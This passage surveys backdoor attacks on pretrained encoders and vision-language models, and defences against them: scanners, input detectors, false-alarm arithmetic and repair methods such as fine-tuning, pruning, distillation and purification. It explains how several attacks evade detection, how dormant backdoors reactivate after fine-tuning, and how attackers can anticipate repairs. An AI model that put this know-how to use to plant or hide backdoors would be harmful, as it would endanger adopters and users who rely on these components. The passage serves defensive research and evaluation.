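Feng and colleagues tried to defeat their own scanner, DECREE, by adding a term to the attacker's loss that makes triggered images less similar to each other. The encoder's score rose to 0.14, so DECREE did not flag it, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to both evade detection and keep a high success rate. However, this test covered only one encoder in one setting, and a backdoor with a 69.9% success rate is still dangerous.

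Later attacks avoided that loss. DRUPE, published in 2024, spreads triggered embeddings out and makes their distribution resemble that of clean ones. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) found that DECREE detected a BadEncoder backdoor in an encoder but missed a DRUPE one, although the DRUPE attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time.

Liu and Zhang ran DECREE, which flags encoders that score below 0.1, on the encoders they had backdoored with BadVision. CLIP scored 0.220 and EVA 0.498, while every version backdoored with BadEncoder scored below 0.1. Raising the threshold would not have separated the BadVision encoders from clean ones, because their scores were close. Encoders backdoored with *IPBA* (2025), an attack that uses imperceptible triggers on encoders that several parties train together, also all scored above 0.1.

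Triggers that cover the whole picture are a more basic problem for DECREE. It scores an encoder by how much of the picture a trigger patch needs to cover, so it may miss a faint pattern spread over every pixel, as Feng's team acknowledges. A low score is therefore a good reason to investigate an encoder, but a high score rules out little beyond older patch attacks.

### Newer scanners and dormant backdoors

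A scanner also has trouble with a backdoor that isn't active yet. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, first train an encoder on the backdoor together with clean data for the adopter's expected task. They then train it to stop giving the target when the trigger is present, and release it. Fine-tuning on clean data reactivates the backdoor.

In one test, the attacker and the adopter used different collections of aerial photographs, and the adopter fine-tuned an entire ResNet-50. The attack success rate afterwards was 94.1%, or 87.5% counting only pictures that the model did not put in the target class before the trigger was added. The attacker needs to know roughly what the adopter's task will be, and the team does not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

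Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against the attack. Six of them, including Neural Cleanse, DECREE and DeDe, did not reliably stop it. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, is a recent scanner that performs trigger inversion with images from outside the model's task. It detected and repaired the backdoored CLIP models, but it works only on CLIP. People who use other encoders should at least rescan them after fine-tuning.

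Text encoders need another kind of search because a defender can't change a word slightly and see whether the result improves. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with AMDET, which searches for an embedding, rather than a word, to insert at the start of a prompt.

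AMDET is based on a pattern observed in backdoored text encoders. When a prompt contains the trigger, the encoder concentrates its attention on the trigger, and the embeddings of all the words in the prompt become similar. AMDET therefore searches for an inserted embedding that makes the words' embeddings similar, moves the prompt far from its original meaning, and has a different effect in an "anchor" model that the defender assumes is clean.

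The team tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones of three types.

| Text encoder | Backdoored encoders caught | Share of flagged encoders that were backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| LongCLIP | 95–98% | 88% |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues don't list false-positive rates, but their figures imply them if each test had as many clean encoders as backdoored ones. On that assumption, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders and no clean SigLIP encoders. In the paper's ablations, AMDET did worse on CLIP with the same settings. Only 76% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored, which implies a false-positive rate near 31%. A team that scans one encoder could follow up a false alarm by hand, but a hub that scans thousands would have too many to check.

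Detection is difficult partly because clean encoders can behave as if they had a backdoor. The team ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and found an embedding that made an image generator draw nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call this a natural backdoor and attribute it to an inherent weakness of the model. AMDET tries to filter out such cases by changing the inserted embedding slightly and measuring how smoothly the search's loss changes, since the loss is smoother around planted backdoors than around natural ones.

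AMDET also depends heavily on the anchor model. Without the anchor's term in the search, AMDET detected none of the backdoored encoders. An adopter without a trustworthy earlier version of the model can't expect the published rates. If the anchor contained the same backdoor, the comparison might miss it.

### What the undetectability proof covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method will detect. If those assumptions hold, no future scanner can catch every backdoor. The assumptions are that some mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve, and much of internet security relies on similar ones.

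Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If an input contains a valid signature, hidden in small changes to its values, the model gives the output the attacker chose. A defender who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the clean model. Someone who can inspect the model's computation might still notice the check.

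The second construction produces a backdoored model that no defender with realistic computing power can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the architecture, weights and training data. It applies only to certain training methods that first generate random features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the features.

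If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no vendor can truthfully claim to detect every possible backdoor in any classifier. But the theorem does not prove that BadEncoder, BadVision or any other attack described here is undetectable. These attacks are not built from hard mathematical problems, and scanners have caught several of them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) discusses this distinction. No one has shown that the second construction works for a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP.

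The proof leaves several kinds of protection possible. It assumes a malicious trainer, so adopters can prevent the attack by training the model themselves, or by supplying the random numbers if they can verify how the trainer used them. The proof covers only attempts to find a backdoor by examining the model, so a user might still notice that a particular input has produced an absurd answer. Defenders may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it first, which is the subject of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), a later paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues.

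### BackdoorIDS and the sudden jump in an embedding

Detecting a triggered input is in one respect easier than detecting a backdoored component, because the input already contains the trigger and the detector doesn't have to search for one. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the suspicious image and the encoder.

The method relies on how an image's embedding changes as the image is gradually covered. The embedding of a clean image drifts steadily. With a triggered image, the encoder responds almost entirely to the trigger, so covering other parts hardly changes the embedding. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to that of the ordinary content.

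BackdoorIDS looks for the jump in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covers them one after another in random order, stopping when three-quarters are hidden.
2. It runs the encoder on every version, which gives a sequence of embeddings.
3. It calculates the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a scaling factor. The result is the radius for clustering.
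4. It groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a method that puts points in one cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them. If there is more than one cluster, it flags the picture.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.0004 apart on average. With a factor of 50, the radius is 0.02, so a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence in two. If the average for a clean picture is 0.004, the radius is 0.2, and small steps keep the whole sequence in one cluster. If the trigger fills a single patch, the chance of covering it among the first five is about 2%, so the radius for a triggered picture is nearly always small.

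The team tested BackdoorIDS on four attacks, one of them with two encoders. Triggered pictures made up 5% of each test set. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, and includes the team's results for DeDe, a detector that tries to reconstruct the picture.

| Attack | Encoder | BackdoorIDS | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% / 17.4% | 89.0% / 18.5% |
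| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 82.8% / 19.2% | 69.9% / 20.9% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% / 28.4% | 70.2% / 25.3% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| BadVision | CLIP, in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% / 23.8% | 7.0% / 29.7% |

BackdoorIDS's detection rates are impressive for a method that uses no clean data, particularly against BadVision, which evaded DECREE. However, the 97% rate comes from only 100 triggered pictures, so its 95% confidence interval is about 92% to 99%. The low rate for DRUPE is less worrying than it looks, because the backdoor worked on only about half of the triggered pictures that BackdoorIDS missed, so roughly 8% of all the triggered pictures both escaped detection and fooled the classifier.

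The false-positive rates are a much bigger problem. Huang and colleagues count a flagged clean picture as a wrong answer, since the user gets no result. On that basis, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.7% in the BadEncoder test and from 61.4% to 46.9% for BadCLIP with the ViT encoder. They consider this loss of accuracy acceptable for the sake of security, but few adopters would agree if they had to reject one ordinary picture in four.

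The DRUPE figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that accuracy fell to 55.95% after filtering, but its counts of passed and flagged pictures imply about 64%. The test is worth rerunning before anyone uses those results.

Using a coarser grid of 8 by 8 patches reduced the false-positive rate for BadCLIP with ViT from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also reduced the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. Increasing the scaling factor also reduces both rates. The team used a factor of 5 for the smaller networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. An adopter can measure false positives at several settings with clean pictures, but needs triggered pictures to measure how each setting affects detection.

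Checking a picture took a moderate amount of time, about 0.03 seconds for the small encoders and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, which needs 9.9 seconds to answer. Detection was stable across ten random orders of covering patches. Heavy JPEG compression affected it more, and detection of BadCLIP with ViT dropped sharply when picture quality fell below 40 out of 100.

The team did not test BackdoorIDS against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to train a trigger whose influence fades gradually as patches disappear, so that the embedding never changes abruptly. Until someone tests such an attack, the detection rates apply only to existing attacks.

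### DeDe and reconstructing the picture

DeDe, the method of Hou and colleagues, checks whether an embedding matches the picture it came from. The defender trains a decoder to rebuild each picture from its embedding and a few small visible patches, which supply colour and texture. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as an aeroplane, the decoder might produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or a meaningless blur. DeDe flags the input because either result differs noticeably from the original picture.

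DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct a picture from its embedding and a small part of the picture itself. The decoder receives about 10% of each picture during training but only about 1% in use, so it then has to rely on the embedding. DeDe flags an input when the reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. The defender needs unlabelled pictures, which can come from a public collection unrelated to the encoder's own data.

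Hou's team reported that DeDe had a detection rate of 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 6.9% for BadEncoder, and 97.6% and 2.4% for DRUPE. Each pair adds up to 100%, as do nearly all the others in their main results. Because half of the test pictures were triggered, this means DeDe flagged almost exactly half of all the pictures each time. The threshold appears to match the share of triggered pictures in the test set, which an adopter would not know.

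The AUC is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. DeDe's AUC was 0.981 for BadEncoder and 0.997 for DRUPE. For BadCLIP it was 0.925 with a decoder trained on ImageNet, which the attacker had also used, but 0.798 with one trained on STL10. The STL10 figure is closer to what adopters should expect, since they seldom have data that match the encoder's.

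Huang's team retested DeDe, also on STL10, and got much weaker results. DeDe flagged only 7% of BadVision's triggered pictures but 29.7% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that reconstruction fails on complex scenes. They were testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but the large gap between the two sets of results gives adopters good reason to test DeDe on their own kind of pictures first.

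Other input detectors need clean data but raise fewer false alarms. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents CleanSight, which compares a vision-language model's attention on each input with its attention on a clean validation set. In the paper's tests, raising the threshold steadily reduced false positives while the detection rate stayed close to 100%. A detector that separates clean and triggered inputs this well is far easier to deploy than one that misses more triggered inputs as false alarms are reduced.

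### Activation clustering on speech data

A developer who holds the training data can search it for poisoned samples. Activation clustering, a method for classifiers, divides the embeddings of all samples with one label into two groups. If an attacker has relabelled triggered samples as "angry", the genuine angry recordings should form one group and the poisoned recordings the other. The developer then deletes the poisoned group and retrains the model.

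Fortier and colleagues applied this to embeddings from the audio encoders they had poisoned. Two of their tasks had no fixed labels, so they had to create groups. For transcription, they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones. For age, where the target was 25, they added the poisoned recordings to those of all speakers aged 18 to 32.

With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks. In the transcription, emotion and age tests, it split the recordings by the speaker's gender. One cluster in the age test was 98% male, and only 35% of its recordings were poisoned. Deleting it would have removed nearly all the men. In the gender test, the poisoned recordings were of men labelled as women, so a split by gender would have exposed them, but the clusters did not divide that way.

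Fortier's team explains that an encoder trained for several tasks stores many facts about each recording, and the trigger is a minor one. With four clusters instead of two, one cluster isolated the poisoned recordings in every task. The team found the number four by trial and error, using their knowledge of which recordings were poisoned. A real defender would not have that knowledge and so could not tell that four was the right number.

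The defender also would not know which of the four clusters to delete. In the emotion test, one cluster consisted mostly of different actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", which looks at least as suspicious as a cluster of recordings with a typewriter click. The usual ways of choosing, such as picking the smallest or most clearly separated cluster, become unreliable as the number of clusters grows.

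A developer who knows the speaker's gender and the sentence for each recording could cluster the recordings within each combination of the two, so that neither dominates the clustering. Listening to a few recordings from each cluster might then reveal the click. Nobody has tested this on Fortier's data, and a feature the developer hadn't labelled could still dominate.

Detectors designed for labelled data often fail on CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text, according to a project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software. The page describes detectors that look for CLIP training samples with unusually sparse surroundings in the embedding space. The researchers also found unintentional backdoors in CC3M, a public collection of captioned pictures, and in a popular open-source model trained on it. A flagged sample may therefore reveal a real weakness even if no attacker was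 involved.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of triggered inputs than an adopter would see. Half of Hou's test pictures had a trigger, as did 5% of Huang's. In real use the share might be one in ten thousand. At that rate, even a detector with a low false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them contain a trigger. The layer-by-layer detector that Briglia and colleagues built has a detection rate of 92.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.93% on BLIP, so the expected numbers are

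- true alarms: 100 × 0.924 = about 92
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0993 = about 99,290

Only about one alarm in 1,076 is real. The table repeats the calculation for three other published results.

| Detector and test | Detection / false positives | True alarms | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer detector, BLIP | 92.4% / 9.93% | 92 | 99,290 | 1 in 1,076 |
| Layer-by-layer detector, Qwen3-VL | 100% / 2.6% | 100 | 25,997 | 1 in 261 |
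| BackdoorIDS, BadVision | 97.0% / 23.78% | 97 | 237,776 | 1 in 2,452 |
| BackdoorIDS with a coarse grid, BadCLIP (ViT) | 86.4% / 6.67% | 86 | 66,693 | 1 in 773 |

The detector that catches every triggered input still produces about 26,000 false alarms. BackdoorIDS gives better results with the coarse grid, even though it misses more attacks, because false positives matter much more when triggers are rare. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches every triggered input would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, an adopter would have to test about 30,000 clean inputs without a single false alarm.

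The total number of alarms won't reveal an attack either. In the BLIP example, the number of false alarms would vary by about 300 between batches of a million requests through chance alone, so 92 real alarms would not stand out.

### Using the alarms

An alert identifies an input that someone should examine. Briglia and colleagues say it does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor. Checking the 99,382 alerts in the BLIP example at one minute each would take a person about 1,656 hours, so the defender has to narrow them down automatically.

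One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second, slower test only on flagged inputs. The adopter could send each one to a reference model and keep those where the two models disagree. If this test kept 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, it would leave about 88 of the 92 real alarms and 993 of the 99,290 false ones, so about one in twelve of the remaining alarms would be real. This calculation assumes that clean inputs which confuse the first detector are no more likely than other clean inputs to fail the second test, and the adopter should check this on clean data.

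The remaining alarms are more useful together than one at a time, because a fixed trigger recurs across inputs, whereas false alarms have many causes. The adopter can locate the part of each input that caused the alarm and count repeated features, such as the same character, sticker or sound. A feature that appears much more often among alarms than in ordinary traffic is a candidate trigger. Testing it against a reference model gives much stronger evidence than any number of alarms. Some attackers use a different pattern for each input, which counting will not find.

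The system also needs a way to handle flagged inputs. Blocking them all would turn away one user in ten in the BLIP example, which might be acceptable for a door lock with a guard nearby but probably not for a search engine. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot models, uses graded responses. It lets ordinary camera images through, tries to repair a suspicious region when it can find one, and otherwise switches to a fail-safe response. The steps that need the most computation run only after the first detector raises an alarm, so clean images need little extra processing.

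How to respond to an alarm depends on the harm a wrong output could cause. A photo-tagging service can log its alarms and check them for patterns once a week. A surgical system could show the surgeon a warning and a second model's mask, but surgeons will soon ignore the warnings if they appear on one frame in ten. Such a system needs a detector with a much lower false-positive rate, or a component its adopter has less reason to suspect.

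## Removing a backdoor from a component

An adopter who finds a backdoor can try to repair the component or replace it. If the backdoor is in the supplier's code, changing the weights will not remove it, so the adopter should first load the weights into a trusted implementation. The table lists the remaining options, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Option | What it changes | What the adopter needs | How failure shows |
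|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on clean data | The existing weights | A small clean dataset | The trigger still works, or works again after more training |
| Prune | Deletes some channels or neurons | Clean inputs to rank them | Attack success falls only when clean performance does |
| Distil | Trains a new encoder to imitate the old one | Clean data and the means to train an encoder | The new encoder also responds to the trigger, or has lost useful features |
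| Purify | Each input or embedding, but not the component | A generative model or trusted encoders, run on every input | Triggered inputs get a different wrong answer |
| Replace | The whole component | A trustworthy alternative, and data to refit the parts around it | The trigger still works, so the fault may be elsewhere |

### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data neither maintains nor penalises a backdoor. If the weights that carry the backdoor hardly affect clean outputs, training is likely to change them little. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make an encoder forget useful features.

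Pruning is meant to remove the part of the network that responds to the trigger. In the simplest version, the adopter runs clean inputs through the network and removes the channels that respond least. Fine-pruning adds a fine-tuning step to recover lost accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the neurons slightly and removes the most sensitive ones, on the theory that backdoor neurons are more sensitive than others.

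In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on small image encoders with BadEncoder backdoors. Each method used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the pretraining data. The table gives averages over six pairings of pretraining data and task. NAD, MEDIC and the team's own MIMIC are forms of distillation.

| Repair | Clean performance | Attack success rate |
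|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 97.67% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17% | 17.54% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.64% | 20.99% |
| ANP | 69.29% | 32.49% |
| Unlearning a trigger found by DECREE | 68.71% | 78.10% |
| NAD | 71.48% | 18.69% |
| MEDIC | 65.79% | 13.95% |
| MIMIC | 76.77% | 8.14% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect but lowered accuracy by about eight points. Pruning was less predictable. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, fine-pruning reduced attack success to 6.63% on traffic signs but only to 63.36% on house numbers. Another pruning method, ANP, left attack success at 75.93% on STL10 photographs.

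The house-number results need a baseline, because clean encoders often give the attacker's digit too. Fine-tuning left rates of 33.77% and 32.33%, lower than those of the clean encoders in the original BadEncoder experiments, so there may have been no backdoor left to remove. The comparison doesn't include a clean encoder put through the same repair, which would show whether any of the backdoor remained.

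DECREE can use trigger inversion to find a pattern that exposes a backdoored encoder, but training the encoder to ignore that pattern did little to stop the real trigger (see the DECREE row).

### Distilling into a new encoder

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. When it is used to remove a backdoor, the teacher is the suspect encoder or a partly repaired copy, and both networks process clean images. The aim is for the student to learn the teacher's useful features without its backdoor.

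Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared ways of distilling a backdoored encoder using 5% of the clean pretraining data. They made four teachers by treating each copy of the backdoored encoder with one of fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP or unlearning an inverted trigger. The student started as the backdoored encoder, an encoder with random weights, or a randomly initialized encoder "warmed up" by training on the clean pictures. They also tried six losses. Some compare the teacher's and student's embeddings, some their layers, and some their attention maps, which record where in a picture each layer responds most.

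The best combination overall was a fine-tuned teacher, a warmed-up student and a loss on attention maps. The table shows results for BadEncoder with that teacher and loss, averaged over three tasks.

| Encoder | Clean performance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 75.92% | 99.17% |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 68.03% | 21.60% |
| Student that started as the backdoored encoder | 69.54% | 27.51% |
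| Student that started blank | 70.22% | 17.48% |
| Student that started warmed up | 68.81% | 15.27% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher. Distillation lowered attack success by at most about six more points, and when the student started from the backdoored encoder, attack success was higher than after fine-tuning alone. The team recommends this warm-up because blank students can lose a lot of accuracy. That happened with some of the other teachers, in one case leaving 19.46% accuracy on traffic signs, but with the fine-tuned teacher the blank student was about as accurate as the warmed-up one.

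A low attack success rate can also mean that the repair has ruined the encoder. In a test that used a different attention loss and an attack that poisons the pretraining data, attack success on traffic signs fell to 0.20%, but accuracy was only 12.88%.

Distillation also failed in some cases. When the trigger covered about a fifth of the picture, attack success on STL10 was still 36.27% after distillation. Among three newer attacks, distillation cut the success rate from 44.05% to 9.68% for CTRL and from 76.68% to 11.37% for DRUPE, but only from 52.45% to 40.95% for BLTO. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO is harder to remove because it optimises the trigger together with the encoder's features, which entangles the backdoor with ordinary features.

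### How MIMIC decides what the student should learn

MIMIC always starts with a blank student. It uses mutual information to decide which of the teacher's layers the student should imitate most closely. For two quantities X and Z,

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where

- H(X) = the uncertainty about X
- H(X | Z) = the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known

If X is the result of a fair coin toss, H(X) is one bit. A Z that reveals the result has one bit of mutual information with X, and a Z that has nothing to do with the toss has none. MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the teacher's final embedding, using clean pictures, and gives layers with more of it a larger weight β. The student then minimises

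L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2

where

- L0 = the distance between the teacher's and the student's embeddings of the same picture
- L1 = the student's ordinary contrastive loss
- L2 = the difference between their attention maps, added up over the layers with the weights β

In the comparison of repairs above, MIMIC had the lowest attack success rate and did not reduce accuracy on average. But accuracy rose by 6.6 and 7.5 points in the two pairings with house numbers and fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points in the other four. Anyone using a similar encoder should expect to lose a little accuracy on most tasks.

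The theory behind the weights is weaker than the results. Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final embedding never falls from one layer to the next, and conclude that the last layer holds most of the benign features. But the proof applies to any network in which each layer sees only the previous layer's output, with or without a backdoor, so it can't separate benign features from malicious ones. They also measured almost no mutual information for triggered pictures, which would be expected if the backdoor gives all those pictures nearly the same embedding, because the embedding then has little uncertainty for any layer to reduce. The weights may work simply because they emphasise later layers.

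However, the attention loss clearly matters. Without it, using only L0 and L1, the attack success rate on the blank student was 69.04%. A student can therefore acquire a backdoor while imitating a teacher on clean pictures, which contradicts the simplest argument for distillation.

Two of the paper's supporting tests are weak. One applied MIMIC to clean encoders to check that the repair does no harm. The reported accuracies on three tasks were 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%, identical to those for the backdoored encoders. This is more likely a copying mistake than a coincidence, so the harm to a clean encoder is still unknown. The other test used a version of BadEncoder modified to evade MIMIC, and the repair reduced its success rate from 33.29% to 11.88%. But the modified attack was already weak before the repair, and a serious attacker would keep improving it.

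The two 2024 studies share several researchers, and both ran NAD on a CIFAR10 encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor for house numbers. The attack success rate after NAD was 29.84% in one study and 51.71% in the other. The studies used slightly different amounts of clean data, but a 22-point gap suggests that small differences between repairs in either study may not be repeatable.

Both studies used small networks and small pictures. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests a repair called TSC on CLIP. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. TSC uses this property to train a path of intermediate models between the suspect model and a reordered version of it, then takes the repaired weights from that path. On German traffic signs, TSC cut attack success from 99.40% to 5.32%, while MCR, an older repair based on a similar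 idea, left it at 99.21%. TSC also reduced accuracy from 82.36% to 72.42%. The paper attributes losses like this to the repair data, which were everyday scenes that look little like traffic signs. Adopters should therefore repair an encoder with pictures that resemble those in their own task, and measure the accuracy loss on that task.

### DEFUSE and other ways to purify

Purification leaves the backdoor in the component and is meant to stop it from affecting the output. It takes little time to set up, but the adopter has to run extra computation on every input.

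*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper for November's ACM Multimedia conference, uses a generative prior, which is what an image generator has already learned about natural pictures. The defender fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public generator, to draw pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. Like DeDe, DEFUSE then checks whether the picture drawn from an input's embedding matches the original. It uses DINOv2, an encoder the defender trusts, to compare what the two pictures show, whereas DeDe compares their pixels.

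DEFUSE is therefore mainly a detector, and it does not repair the model's weights. It detected 93.4% of BadEncoder's triggered images, 92.2% of BadCLIP's and 80.2% of DRUPE's. If half the test images contained a trigger, as the other scores suggest, its false-positive rate ranged from about 8% to 23% across seven attacks, which is too high for a service where triggers are rare.

The same generator can purify a picture by adding some noise and redrawing it. The results look very good if one only checks that the picture no longer gets the attacker's label, but worse if one also checks whether the new label is correct.

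| Attack | Attack success, before and after | Correct labels, before and after | Backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Backdoor | 95.2% → 8.0% | 0.0% → 22.0% | 62.9% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 28.4% | 60.1% |

The column of correct labels starts at zero, so it must refer to triggered pictures. After purification, most of them still got a wrong label, though seldom the attacker's. Chen and colleagues don't report how purification affects clean pictures, which matters more to an adopter because nearly all inputs are clean. *SemPurify* (2026), which also purifies inputs, defines a better set of measures for classifiers: accuracy on purified clean pictures, attack success on purified triggered pictures, and the share of the latter that get their original label.

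A developer who has the training data can use DEFUSE to remove poisoned samples and then retrain the model. In one comparison of methods, 1% of the samples were poisoned and each method could discard up to 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 73.4% of BadCLIP's poisoned samples, but the attack still succeeded 73.1% of the time on the retrained encoder, so removing most of the poisoned samples may achieve little. With an added classifier trained on 10,000 clean images, DEFUSE found 99.9% of the poisoned samples and attack success fell to zero.

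The DEFUSE project's Hugging Face page, *DEFUSE checkpoints*, offers the fine-tuned parts of the generator and a deliberately backdoored CLIP encoder. Neither is a repaired encoder, and the page warns people not to deploy the backdoored one as a trusted encoder.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) purifies the embedding instead of the picture. It relies on the observation that large encoders trained independently tend to place the same pictures close together. The defender runs several trusted encoders on the same input and trains a small network to predict the suspect encoder's clean embedding from their embeddings and a noisy copy of the suspect encoder's own. When a trigger changes only the suspect encoder's embedding, the trusted embeddings move the prediction back toward the clean one. Training needs no labels or triggered samples.

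The paper also offers a guarantee, but it concerns detection rather than removal, and it covers only embeddings paired at random with those of a different picture. An attacker's embeddings are not random, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a carefully designed backdoor. An adopter who trusts DINOv2 enough to correct a suspect encoder with it should first check whether DINOv2 could replace that encoder.

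### The four defences tried on BadVSFM

Zhang and colleagues, who designed BadVSFM, tried four defences on their backdoored SAM 2. Fine-tuning and pruning change the model's weights. Spectral Signatures and STRIP look for suspicious samples or inputs and do not repair the model.

Spectral Signatures searches the training data for poisoned samples. For each label, it takes the model's embeddings of the samples, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned samples often lie far from the average along that direction, so the developer removes the most extreme samples and retrains the model. An adopter who has the weights but not the training data can't use this method.

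STRIP checks one input at a time while the model is in use. It blends the input with several clean pictures and runs the model on each blend. An ordinary picture's label usually changes because blending hides its content, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label, so STRIP flags inputs whose output is unusually stable.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by clean mIoU on DAVIS.

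| Defence | Click | Box | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% / 0.556 | 92.2% / 0.852 | 48.3% / 0.895 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% of clean data | 97.4% / 0.655 | 90.8% / 0.860 | 49.3% / 0.891 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of clean data | 97.8% / 0.784 | 98.4% / 0.804 | 44.1% / 0.885 |
| Pruning 5 channels | 91.5% / 0.544 | 92.3% / 0.850 | 46.7% / 0.894 |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% / 0.538 | 96.6% / 0.843 | 42.4% / 0.888 |
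| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% / 0.820 | 88.8% / 0.866 | 53.2% / 0.890 |
| STRIP | 97.9% / 0.834 | 92.2% / 0.876 | 53.0% / 0.891 |

No defence brought attack success close to the clean model's rates, but the paper overstates the failure of fine-tuning. It describes all three attack success results with 10% of the clean data as increases, but success with an outline fell from 48.3% to 44.1%. It also concludes that fine-tuning and pruning mostly hurt normal segmentation, although fine-tuning on 10% of the data lowered mIoU with a box and raised it considerably with a click. An adopter who tested only with clicks would have seen a large improvement and might have concluded that the repair had worked.

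The last two rows are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report detection or false-positive rates, the natural results for a screening method. STRIP doesn't change the model, so it is unclear why mIoU with a click rose to 0.834. The team may have retrained the model without the flagged samples or scored only the frames that passed.

The paper's explanation is also puzzling. It attributes the failure of both methods to the empty mask, which makes the predictions nearly constant, but constant predictions are what STRIP is designed to detect. STRIP may have failed because clean frames also give stable masks when they are blended, since the prompt still indicates where the object is. STRIP would then have no difference to detect.

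These tests leave open whether BadVSFM can be removed. The attack's designers ran them, and they state that fully adapting existing defences to video segmentation was beyond the scope of their work. They pruned at most 30 channels, all from one layer, and tested one trigger on one model. They didn't try distillation or the repair that their stage ablation suggests, which is to put Meta's original image encoder back and retrain the decoder.

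Success against a known attack is equally poor evidence that a repair method is reliable. Fine-tuning removed most of BadEncoder's effect here, but not BadVSFM's or TransTroj's. Most of the attacks that repairs defeat were not built to resist them. An attacker who expects a particular repair can simulate it while planting the backdoor, as Dormant Backdoor does with fine-tuning.

### When to keep a repaired component and when to replace it

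Replacing a component removes any backdoor confined to it, even one nobody has found. The adopter has to retrain the parts that depended on the old component's embeddings, and may lose whatever the supplier's version did better. The adopter can measure that loss before switching. If the trigger still works afterwards, the backdoor may be in another part, the new component may derive from the same tampered source, or the trigger may fool clean models too.

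Once an adopter has confirmed a deliberate backdoor, replacement should be the default. One encoder can hold several backdoors, so removing the effect of one trigger says little about whether there are others. Keeping a repaired component makes sense only if no acceptable replacement exists and the component passes every one of these tests, with the limits set before the repair begins:

1. The adopter has a trigger that worked reliably before the repair. Without one, there is no way to measure whether the repair succeeded.
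2. The trigger now produces the target no more often than in a clean reference model that went through the same repair. The test should include the trigger in other sizes and positions. If the reference rate is close to zero, 300 triggered inputs without a single success put the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.
3. Triggered inputs get correct outputs about as often as the same inputs without the trigger.
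4. The trigger changes the component's embeddings no more than it changes the reference model's. In the speech pipeline, clean retraining erased a backdoor from the output while the encoder still reacted to the trigger.
5. Clean performance stays within the agreed limit for every class, prompt type and task that matters.
6. All these results hold after the planned fine-tuning and merging, since clean training can activate a backdoor.

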